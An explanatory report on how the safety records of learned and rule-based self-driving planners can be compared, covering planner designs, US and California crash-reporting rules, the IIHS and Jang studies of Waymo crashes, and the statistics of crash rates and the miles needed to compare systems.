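# Comparing the Safety Records of Learned and Hand-Written Driving Systems

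## Learned and hand-written driving systems, and what "failure prediction" means

A driving system, which engineers call the stack, is all the software that drives a vehicle, from reading the sensors to controlling the steering and brakes. Some systems choose manoeuvres with a neural network trained on data, usually recordings of people driving. Others follow rules and search procedures that engineers wrote by hand, and many combine the two approaches. It is hard to establish whether either kind fails less often, because the two kinds share many parts, drive in different places and often have a human ready to step in.

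### From the sensors to the steering wheel

The classical design is a chain of modules, each of which passes its output to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists the usual modules as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, along with a layer that locates the vehicle on a map. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second down a two-way street. A delivery van is parked 40 metres ahead, with half of it in the lane. Another car is approaching from 80 metres away, also at 10 metres per second.

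Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) record the street. Perception turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as a van of a certain length and width at speed zero and an oncoming car at speed 10. The next module forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. Papers usually call this step prediction, but calling it forecasting avoids confusion with failure prediction. Here the forecast puts the oncoming car beside the van in four seconds, when the self-driving car would also get there. The planner decides where the vehicle goes next and how fast, in this case whether to wait behind the van or swing out around it. Control then converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking.

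Information is lost each time one module passes its output to the next. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that perception typically passes on only a box and a class label for each object. A human driver would notice that a van's hazard lights are flashing and its back doors are open, but a planner that is given only a box and a label receives neither fact. Modules also pass on errors. If perception places the van half a metre too close to the kerb, every later module works from the wrong position.

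### A hand-written planner and the parked van

Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects*, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system, sets out rules for this situation. The module first checks whether the van is parked, which requires that it has stopped and is well away from the centre of the lane. The module calculates how far the van has pulled over as a share of how far it could have, and this share must exceed a threshold. It treats any vehicle inside an intersection as not parked. In doubtful cases, it also checks how long the vehicle has been stopped and how near it is to a traffic light or a crossing, since the vehicle may only be waiting.

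Then comes the path. By default the module leaves at least 0.7 metres beside a parked vehicle, against 0.2 metres beside one that has merely stopped, because someone may open a door or climb out. It adds up to 0.3 metres more where there is room. The length of road that the swerve needs follows from a formula:

D = 4v · (l / 2j)^(1/3)

Here v is the car's speed, l the sideways shift and j the permitted jerk, which is the rate at which the sideways acceleration changes. A shift of two metres at 10 metres per second, with a jerk of 1 metre per second cubed, takes 40 metres. The module is designed to leave another 20 metres before the shift so that the indicator can flash for two seconds. The car in the example has only 40 metres in total, so it must slow down or swerve more sharply. The module has a rule that relaxes the jerk limit when the obstacle is close.

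A single setting determines whether the car may use the oncoming lane. If it may not, the car stops when it cannot fit past the obstacle in its own lane, according to Autoware's tuning guide. If it may, the module checks the planned path against the oncoming car, and the car stops short of the van and waits if the manoeuvre looks unsafe.

Anyone can read these rules and work out where the module will fail. It gives way only before the swerve begins. If an oncoming car appears during the swerve, the module has no rule to follow and an operator has to override it. The module also cannot handle a car that has broken down in the middle of the lane on its own, because its inputs do not distinguish that car from one waiting in a queue.

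Other hand-written planners rely more on search. For *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen of them from textbook parts, each pairing a method that picks the path with one that picks the speed. One path method lays a grid of half-metre squares over the street, blocks those too close to the van and finds the best-scoring route through the rest. One speed method draws a graph of distance against time, blocks the cells in which the oncoming car would come too close and finds the best-scoring speed profile through the rest. That profile may have the van go first, or stop and let the other car by. Industrial planners use the same elements on a larger scale. The one described in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) computes a trajectory for each lane in parallel and compares the results. Search does not remove the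 difficulty with queues, though. Like Autoware's module, and for the same reason, Look's planners do not route around a vehicle stopped squarely in the lane.

### A learned planner and the parked van

In a learned planner, nobody writes down what "parked" means. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early example from Waymo. The network receives a picture of the street from above that shows the map, the route, the state of the traffic lights, and a box for every other vehicle. It outputs ten points marking where the car should be over the next two seconds. It learned by copying about 60 days of continuous human driving.

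Bansal and colleagues tested a network trained only to copy human drivers in 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, using four starting positions and five starting speeds. It hit the car about half the time and got stuck behind it in some of the other runs. The recorded drivers had seldom left a good position, so the network had few examples of how to recover from a bad one. Once its own small errors had moved the car off the usual line, its inputs no longer resembled its training data. The researchers then shifted the recorded paths by up to half a metre, so that the training data included recoveries and artificial collisions, and penalised any plan that overlapped another vehicle or left the road. They also dropped the copying target for a random half of the examples. The final version hit the parked car in 10% of the approaches, some of which left too little time to swerve.

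Training methods have changed since 2018. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence in which a model first imitates human drivers and then improves by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for keeping safe margins, driving smoothly and needing fewer interventions. Much of this stage takes place in simulation, where engineers can create difficult situations, such as an awkwardly parked van, as often as they like.

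### Where the learning sits

Both planners receive the van as a box, which in nearly all current systems is drawn by a neural network. Kapse notes that perception models in modular systems depend heavily on data labelled by people. Hu (2025), in *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning*, outlines the older pipeline at Motional, a self-driving car developer, and calls only the planning step "rule-based". The distinction between learned and hand-written systems therefore mostly concerns the planner.

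Crash counts for "hand-written" systems can include failures of their learned parts, such as hitting a van that the detector missed. Look tried to separate perception errors from planning errors by having a learned planner and hand-written ones drive in simulation on the output of the same perception network. The learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 131 of those, the best hand-written planner also hit one, and Look could not determine whether perception or planning was to blame.

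Hybrid planners combine hand-written and learned parts. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a rule-based planner and a learned planner each propose a path. Hand-written code discards any path on which it predicts the vehicle will cause a collision within two seconds, then scores the remaining paths and picks the best. If it discards both, the car brakes hard in a straight line. In Motional's newer planner, a network proposes some paths, an optimizer adds others, and a learned ranking model chooses among them. Le Large and colleagues observe that most learning-based planners end in a fixed procedure that selects or refines the final path, so purely learned planners are rarer than the label "learned" suggests.

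End-to-end models are at the far end of the scale. Engineers train them as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving plan, so an error in the final plan adjusts every earlier stage, including perception. If flashing hazard lights help to tell a parked van from a waiting one, the model can learn to keep that information. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. It says that these systems still have internal structure and are end-to-end because their parts learn together around the final driving behaviour. The end-to-end model in Look's experiment has separate modules for tracking, mapping and forecasting, which is why Look could replace its planner.

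### What each design ought to do well and badly

In the usual view, hand-written planners are predictable and open to inspection but cope poorly with situations their programmers did not foresee. Learned planners adapt to the variety of real traffic but sometimes break safety rules for reasons that are hard to find. Le Large and colleagues start from this view, as does *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of whether planners obey traffic signs. *TrafficSignBench* adds that the training objectives of learned planners seldom include traffic law, which makes violations in unfamiliar conditions harder to detect and correct.

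A single hand-written rule is easy to inspect, but thousands of them are much harder. For example, one rule might require a car to leave 0.7 metres when passing a parked van, and another might forbid it to enter the oncoming lane. Both rules are sensible, but on a street too narrow to satisfy both, the car is stuck until the van drives off. Hu reports that as rules multiply, they interact in unintended ways and debugging gets harder, though Hu is also arguing for Motional's own change of design.

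Researchers disagree about how well learned systems handle rare situations. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect large end-to-end models to generalize better than rules because they have trained on many more situations, while Kapse lists rare situations among the weaknesses of end-to-end learning. In Look's simulations, the learned planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 runs and the best hand-written one in 13, although the learned planner should have done better if adaptability is what counts. This result comes from one learned planner in one simulator, but it shows that the expected advantage does not always appear.

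Failures without an evident reason are easier to document. Bansal and colleagues describe how a network that receives its own recent motion as an input may learn to stop at a stop sign only when it is already slowing down, because in the recordings the car always slows down before it stops. Such a network would match the recorded human driving very well but never stop when it drove by itself.

Some newer models write out a reason before they act, but the written reason is weak evidence of the real one until someone has tested that particular model. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that generates a chain of reasoning and then a trajectory. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) checked whether the trajectories of such models go the way the text says. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version,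 ended up on its stated side, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. Another model, AutoVLA, did so in 187 of 202. Part of the mismatch may come from measuring the side on which the trajectory ends, because a car that steers around a van and returns to its lane ends near the middle.

### Automation levels, operating domain and exposure

A driving system's record also depends on what the human in the car is there to do. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary, sorts driving features into six levels from 0 to 5, of which three matter most here:

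- **Level 2, partial automation.** The system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible.
- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The system does all the driving, but a human must be ready to take over if something goes wrong. The standard's example is a feature for heavy traffic on access-controlled freeways.
- **Level 4, high automation.** The system also deals with its own failures, for instance inside a mapped boundary around a city centre.

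The automation level describes the feature in use at the time and the role its designers gave the human. A person using a level 2 feature is still the driver, even while looking at a phone. The level does not indicate whether the planner is learned or hand-written.

The freeway and the city centre in these examples are operating domains, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the system. Exposure is the amount of driving in which a failure could have happened, usually measured in miles. Ten crashes in a hundred thousand miles is a thousand times the crash rate of ten in a hundred million. Even equal rates per mile can mislead if one system drives mostly in a city centre and the other mostly on a freeway.

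### Two meanings of "failure prediction"

"Failure prediction" can mean forecasting a failure rate, such as how many crashes per million miles a fleet will have next year or in a city where it has never driven. The forecast is based on the fleet's past failures and the miles it has driven, and it has a margin of error. Regulators and companies can use it to help decide whether the cars should be on the road.

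"Failure prediction" can also mean warning about one particular failure, seconds before it happens. A failure predictor is a program that runs alongside the driving system and estimates whether the car is about to fail. If it raises an alarm, a human driver or a simpler planner takes over, or the car makes an emergency stop.

Neither kind of prediction can replace the other. Suppose a system scrapes one parked van in every 50,000 it passes. Knowing that rate exactly would not reveal which van it will scrape next, so the car would drive past all of them in the same way. A warning two seconds before the scrape could prevent it, but the number of warnings does not give the rate of scrapes unless one also knows how many warnings were false and how many scrapes came without a warning.

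The two-second collision check in Le Large and colleagues' hybrid planner is a very simple failure predictor, with emergency braking as its fallback. It assumes that everything nearby will keep its present speed and direction, which is reasonable for a parked van but not for a driver who suddenly swerves. Learned forecasts can also miss sudden changes in movement. In Look's simulations they failed to predict cars turning towards the vehicle, and against those cars the best hand-written planner did no better than the learned one. A failure predictor that uses the same forecasts as the planner will tend to miss the same cars.

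## Counting failures by the same rule for every system

Before dividing failures by miles, an analyst has to decide what belongs to one system and which events are failures. The same four years of crash reports can make Waymo's driverless taxis look about three times as safe as human drivers or more than twice as dangerous, depending only on which crashes the analyst counts.

### What counts as one system

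A company's name covers many systems, because developers keep replacing their software. A record for "Waymo, 2021 to 2024" therefore averages over versions that are no longer in use. Giving each version its own record solves that problem but leaves each with few miles and very few crashes. Sensors also have to match, because a fleet without lidar may hit a van that it never detected, whichever planner it uses. In Look's simulations, the planners shared one perception network, but fleets on public roads seldom allow that control.

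A test driver who takes the wheel in time prevents a crash, so a supervised fleet's safety record reflects both the system and the driver. Driverless operation needs a separate record, though even then someone may be helping remotely. If a parked van blocks the lane, a remote assistant might confirm that it is parked and that the car may cross the centre line, while a remote driver would steer the car around it. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV's announcement of the state's latest rules, lists permitting and training requirements for both jobs. Miles under a remote driver are human driving, but a crash report may not show which kind of help the car was getting.

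Handovers also need a rule, because the software is off at impact if a test driver takes over half a second earlier. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company that used a one-second window in its own statistics would count fewer crashes from the same driving.

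The crash reports are free to download from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, which lists what the files contain, including the company, the make and model, the road surface, what the vehicle hit and a written narrative. The list does not include whether the planner is learned or hand-written. An analyst has to find that out elsewhere for each software version, and companies may ask NHTSA to keep the version name confidential.

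### What counts as a failure

Suppose the car from the earlier example swings out around the parked van, crosses a solid line and clips the van's mirror, cracking one of its own sensors. Nobody is hurt, but the car will not drive on, and the company sends a truck to fetch it. This event counts as a contact, a crash that the vehicle caused, a traffic violation and a stranding. It is probably also a police-reportable crash, since the van's owner was not there to settle the matter. It would not appear in a count of injury crashes. If a test driver had taken the wheel a second before the contact, the event would have counted as a disengagement, perhaps with a traffic violation.

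| Measure | What it captures | How the count can change while the driving stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Every touch, down to a scuffed bumper | Better sensors and logging reveal more scrapes |
| Police-reportable crash | Crashes that a reasonable driver would report | A vague account of the damage makes a crash look minor |
| Injury crash | Harm to people | Cars that travel empty have no passengers to hurt |
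| Crash the vehicle caused | The system's own errors | The company writes the account from which others assign blame |
| Disengagement | Moments when the system or its test driver gave up | The company tells test drivers to take over sooner or later |
| Traffic violation | Unlawful driving, whether or not it does harm | Police watch some streets more than others |
| Stranded vehicle | A system that stops safely but cannot continue | A remote assistant frees the car before the stop counts |

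Most comparisons with human drivers use police-reportable crashes, because they are more common than injury crashes, more serious than minor contacts, and recorded for human drivers. Injury crashes matter most to the public, but they are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its count is reliable. Minor contacts are common, but a fleet could halve them without preventing any injuries.

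A single measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. A planner that stops whenever it is unsure will have few crashes and many strandings. By crash count alone, waiting behind the parked van until its driver returns is the safest choice. A hand-written rule against entering the oncoming lane makes a planner wait like this, while a learned planner with the same crash count may have got past the van. Comparing the two designs only by crash count would miss that difference.

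Counting only the crashes that a vehicle caused requires someone to judge the cause, though it seems fairest to the system. Researchers often record instead whether the vehicle struck or was struck, which the position of the damage usually shows. This doesn't establish fault. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag and gets hit from behind counts as the struck vehicle, even if its braking helped cause the crash.

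### The federal crash reports

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version, issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle that contributes to a collision between two others counts as involved in the crash, even if it touches neither.

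What a company must report depends on the automation level. For levels 3 to 5, which NHTSA calls automated driving systems (ADS), the company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that, the company has to report a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. For level 2 systems, companies do not file monthly reports, and a tow alone does not require a five-day report.

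The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025. NHTSA designed it and its exceptions to filter out minor bumps in which another driver hits a stationary automated car, which had made up much of the reported data. An operator's count could therefore fall in the summer of 2025 with no change in how its cars drove. Crashes in which the automated car struck something should also have become a larger share of the reports, because fewer reports involved automated cars being struck. A trend line that spans June 2025 needs a correction for both effects.

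The rules for levels 2 and 4 do not match either. Companies must report a crash in which a driverless car dents a parked van, but not the same crash involving a level 2 car. Only crashes that involve a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a strike on a vulnerable road user appear in both sets of reports, and even those are hard to compare. NHTSA warns that most level 2 cars are privately owned and that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

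The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive them. When NHTSA sought to renew its authority to collect the reports, several commenters asked for changes. NHTSA kept the order as it was in its reply, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It said the order was designed to give early warning of defects, not to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and argued that requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to its burden. NHTSA can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation. It also plans a rulemaking to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for mileage.

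The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would set up a national repository of serious crashes and require manufacturers to report their total automated miles every quarter for at least five years, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House committee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. A rival proposal, Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act*, would add unplanned stoppages to the reports and break down mileage by model, software version, road type, location and whether anyone was inside, according to congress.wiki's *AV Safety Data Act*. The breakdown by software version would be the most useful item in either bill for comparing planners, because a single company-wide total could not separate an old planner from its replacement.

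### California's reports and the trouble with disengagements

California has long required more. Companies with a permit to test self-driving cars had to report every crash within ten days, regardless of how slight it was or whether a human or the computer was driving. Once a year, they also reported each disengagement and the miles their test vehicles had driven in autonomous mode. Because both figures were in the same document, anyone could rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

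That ranking is nearly useless for comparing safety. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. Company A tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. They do so 100 times, and in 2 of those cases the car would otherwise have crashed. Company B tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely. They take over 20 times, and in 4 of those cases the car would otherwise have crashed. Company B ranks higher because it has one-fifth as many disengagements, but its system would have crashed twice as often without the drivers. Company B also let its cars get closer to real danger to get the better number, and publishing the ranking rewards it for that.

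The choice of roads makes the problem worse, since a company can drive its 100,000 miles on wide suburban streets where few situations call for a disengagement. The count also doesn't distinguish a sensor fault on an empty road from a swerve towards a cyclist. Once a company removes its test drivers, no one is left in the vehicle to disengage the system, so the measure no longer suits the fleets whose safety matters most.

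Disengagements can still be useful when examined individually. In House testimony in January 2026, Brooks (2026) objected that the SELF DRIVE Act would limit reporting to crashes and deprive regulators of warnings that could prevent the next crash. That is a good argument for collecting disengagements, but it does not make totals comparable between companies. Within one company, a sudden rise would deserve attention if the drivers and their instructions had stayed the same.

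California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV announcement lists system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking as the new safety metrics and does not mention disengagements. The rules also expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled, with some provisions taking effect in stages. Police can now send a company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of its cars commits a moving violation, which should produce the first official count of violations in the state. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules do not change robotaxi companies' separate obligations to the California Public Utilities Commission.

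Some of the new metrics have weaknesses too. Hard braking is the correct response when a child runs into the road, and a planner that always avoids it will hit more children. Immobilizations are less ambiguous, provided that every company starts timing them at the same point.

### From 736 crashes to one rate

A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, is a good model for anyone using the federal reports. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed from 2021 to 2024 and compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. The IIHS summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), describes the steps.

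The researchers first removed hundreds of redundant records. Under the earlier rules, one crash could generate several reports, because companies filed updates and more than one company might be responsible for the same vehicle. Next they dropped events in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred. This step removed about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736.

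The researchers then judged from the crash accounts whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They coded a crash as police-reportable if an airbag had deployed, because of the likely impact speed and the price of a new airbag, and as unlikely to be reported if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. In total, they counted 159 crashes, or 22%, as police-reportable, including some they had marked "maybe". Waymo had 89 of them, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and all other companies 10.

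Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 25 happened with a human supervising and 64 in driverless operation. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the period, so they had roughly 1.3 such crashes per million miles. This was 68% below the human rate, which must therefore have been about 4 per million miles, or some 200 crashes over the same distance.

The result depends heavily on the reasonable-person test. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 455 driverless Waymo crashes in the federal reports for those four years. Dividing all of them by 50 million miles gives about 9 per million, more than double the human rate. This comparison is wrong because the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police, while Waymo also had to report small scrapes.

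Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the IIHS researchers had wrongly rejected about 136 driverless crashes, roughly a third of those they rejected. Jang used a language model to apply a similar written test and accepted 26.8% of crashes, compared with the IIHS researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, from 64 crashes to 79, the reduction would still be about 60%, down from 68%.

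The human crash data also contain errors, which probably make Waymo look worse by comparison. IIHS notes that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, often because drivers fear a higher insurance premium. The study therefore compares the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver should have reported with the crashes that ordinary drivers did report. Even an identical damage threshold would not be neutral, since a light collision that damages only the bumper of an ordinary car may damage a more expensive lidar unit on a Waymo.

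The 68% is an average over four very different cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, but Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024, and with so few crashes the difference could easily be due to chance. If Waymo had driven more of its miles in San Francisco and fewer in Phoenix, the overall reduction would have been smaller with the same software, so the results need to be reweighted by place.

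Crash rates can be calculated only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Cruise's 50 crashes are a better or worse record than Waymo's 89. Companies probably withhold their mileage partly for commercial reasons. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of self-driving companies about why their employers don't share crash and near-crash records. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Mileage reveals much less than a crash recording does, but it would let outsiders rank the companies.

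The procedure is also hard to repeat every year. Teoh and colleagues call the coding of narratives unsustainable as fleets grow, and NHTSA's forecast supports this. The agency expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, while the IIHS study had 736 left to judge from four years of data.

### Comparing crash types when mileage is missing

Jang's study avoids both obstacles. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the narratives, and compared the types of crashes that occurred, which requires no mileage data. The study can therefore include every company that files reports. Jang identified 2,450 separate crashes between 2021 and 2026 from 3,773 filings. The human comparison comes from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. Because that sample ends in 2024, only 828 of the automated crashes could be compared. Of those, either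 456 or 576 were driverless, depending on how "driverless" is defined.

Jang used two definitions of a reportable crash. The first requires at least a suspected minor injury, a tow or a deployed airbag. The second is a written reasonable-person test like the one at IIHS. Jang also varied the treatment of tows and the definition of driverless, and reweighted the human crashes to reflect the conditions in which the automated cars drive. Jang counted a difference as a finding only if it held under all of these variations, and two differences met that standard.

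Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Under the broader definition of driverless, the driverless share was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. Single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a pole, also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share.

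The single-vehicle finding is the more secure. The model's crash types agreed with the coded fields of the reports only 74% of the time, but for single-vehicle crashes Jang could check the direction of the error. The model found all 59 that the coded fields identified and wrongly added a few others, so correcting its errors widens the gap. The coded fields don't allow this check for turns across a path. The model would have to miss more than half of these crashes to produce the gap by mistake, which seems unlikely. But when Jang instead counted every collision with another motor vehicle in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn, the gap narrowed, and against the reweighted human crashes it disappeared. That count deliberately includes too many crashes, so it does not refute the finding, but the finding still depends on the model's classifications.

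Shares cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do. If a fleet's crashes of every type doubled, its shares would stay the same. A type of crash can even make up a larger share while happening less often. In the IIHS results, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, but they had 68% fewer crashes per mile overall. Being rear-ended therefore makes up nearly 1.9 times as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes (0.60 / 0.32). Someone who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that driverless cars are rear-ended more often.

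The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Jang's result. IIHS found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile, which implies a ratio of shares of 0.15 / 0.32, or 0.47. This is within Jang's range, although the two studies used different data on human drivers.

### Who hits whom from behind

Jang also estimated how prone automated cars are to hitting the vehicle in front, using a method called quasi-induced exposure. The method relies on the assumption that vehicles hit from behind are a more or less random sample of traffic, so the number of times a group of vehicles is struck indicates how much that group is on the road. Dividing the number of times the group strikes another vehicle by the number of times it is struck measures how often it causes such crashes, without needing mileage data. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1, because each ordinary rear-end crash has one striking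 and one struck vehicle.

In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150 under the other definitions of a reportable crash. It mostly reflects Waymo, the dominant operator. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

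The method is misleading if automated cars are unusually easy to hit. If they brake abruptly and other drivers run into them, they are struck more often and the ratio looks better than it should. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact. Stronger evidence comes from the mileage-based study, in which Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended others 91% less often per mile than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. Relative to human drivers, those rates are 0.09 and 0.60, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.15, close to Jang's figure. Because Waymo's cars were struck less often than human drivers, the ratio makes them look slightly worse than the true rate of 0.09 does.

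Jang used the coded position of the damage to determine which vehicle struck the other, because classifications based on the companies' narratives can be unreliable. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle. A language model given the companies' own accounts identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them, even though its instructions were to ignore fault and consider only which part of each vehicle made contact. Jang concludes that the companies' framing influenced the model's answers. Human readers may be less susceptible to that framing, but they read the same accounts.

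### Three traps in the federal files

Companies fill in the driver-type field differently for driverless crashes. Waymo enters "None", but Cruise never did and listed a remote operator instead. An analyst who selects only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and may present them as the record of the driverless industry. Adding the remote category raises the total to 576 and lowers Waymo's share to 79%, but may include some crashes in which a person was steering remotely. Jang recommends reporting results both ways.

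Companies tow an automated car whenever it cannot resume driving by itself, even if a knocked sensor is the only thing wrong. A tow is therefore a less reliable sign of serious damage than usual, though analysts like to use it to measure severity. In Jang's full set of crashes, only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 cases, and the other party's vehicle did in 159. Damage cannot explain the difference, because the automated car is usually the stationary one that gets hit. Counting every tow as serious makes reversing crashes look 10.3 times as common a type among driverless cars as among human drivers, and same-direction sideswipes 2.2 times. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no reversing crashes were left and the sideswipe figure fell to 0.34.

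Empty cars distort the injury figures. About 52% of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger, which leaves fewer people to injure. Among the crashes Jang compared on severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap. The adjustment is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may travel different routes and at different times than cars heading to a pickup. IIHS recognized the problem but had no way to adjust for it. Its finding that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile therefore reflects how often the cars travel empty as well as how well they drive.

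## How many miles a comparison needs, and what can stand in for them

IIHS counted 64 driverless crashes for Waymo, but the same software on the same streets could easily have had 55 or 75, because crashes depend partly on chance. A crash rate therefore needs a margin of error, which shrinks as the system drives more miles. It can take a few million miles to show that a good driving system crashes less often than people do, and hundreds of millions to show that it crashes less often than another good system.

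### A crash rate and its margin of error

The usual model treats crashes as a Poisson count. It assumes that every mile carries the same small chance of a crash and that one crash does not make another more or less likely. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the probability of exactly k crashes in m miles is

P(k) = e^(−λm) · (λm)^k / k!

The best estimate of λ is the number of crashes divided by the miles, which for 64 crashes in 50 million miles is 1.28 per million. The margin of error comes from finding the rates that would make 64 a surprising count. At a true rate of 0.99 per million, a fleet would have 64 or more crashes in that distance only 2.5% of the time. At 1.63 per million, it would have 64 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles. For x crashes, a spreadsheet can find both ends from the chi-squared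 distribution:

lower end = χ²(0.025; 2x) / 2m

upper end = χ²(0.975; 2x + 2) / 2m

The first number in each bracket is the quantile and the second is the degrees of freedom.

A common shortcut estimates the 95% range as the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For 64 crashes this gives 0.97 to 1.59 per million miles, which is close enough to the exact range, but the shortcut fails when crashes are few. Waymo's safety data page covers 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025, and its figures imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The shortcut gives −0.4 to 6.4 crashes, but a count can't be negative. The exact range is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so even after 170 million miles the top of the range is 14 times the bottom. Waymo uses exact ranges on its page.

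If there have been no crashes, the formula reduces to the "rule of three". A system with a true crash rate of λ per mile has a probability of e^(−λm) of driving m miles without a crash. This falls to 5% when λm is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/m. A new system with no crashes in its first million miles could still have a true rate of 3 crashes per million. That is below the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS comparison, as given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), but more than twice Waymo's rate.

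### Testing two systems against each other

Suppose system A has 64 crashes in 50 million miles and system B has 48 in another 50 million. B's rate is 0.96 per million miles, 25% below A's. If the two systems were equally safe, each of the 112 crashes would have been as likely to happen to one as to the other. A split at least as uneven as 64 to 48 would then occur about 16% of the time, so this is weak evidence that B is safer.

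If the mileages differ, the coin is weighted. When the true rates are equal, A's share of all the crashes follows a binomial distribution in which each crash falls to A with probability

p = miles of A / (miles of A + miles of B)

If A and B were equally safe, and A had driven 50 million miles and B only 10 million, A should have about five-sixths of the crashes. The same distribution gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates. With 64 crashes for A and 48 for B over equal miles, A's true rate could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.98 times B's, so B might be about twice as safe as A or slightly more dangerous.

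An analyst can work out in advance how many miles would settle the matter:

miles for each system = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (λA + λB) / (λA − λB)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided 5% test, in which two equally safe systems would appear to differ 5% of the time. The 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 1.28 and 0.96 crashes per million miles, the formula gives about 170 million miles for each system, by which time A would have had about 220 crashes and B about 165. Each system would have to drive about as far as Waymo's whole driverless fleet had driven by the end of 2025.

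Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the miles needed. A comparison with human drivers needs far fewer miles because the difference is larger. Telling Waymo's 1.28 from a fixed human rate of 4.06 takes only about 3 million miles. A developer can therefore show that its system beats human drivers long before anyone can tell whether a learned planner would have done better than a hand-written one.

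### Deaths, in 2016 and now

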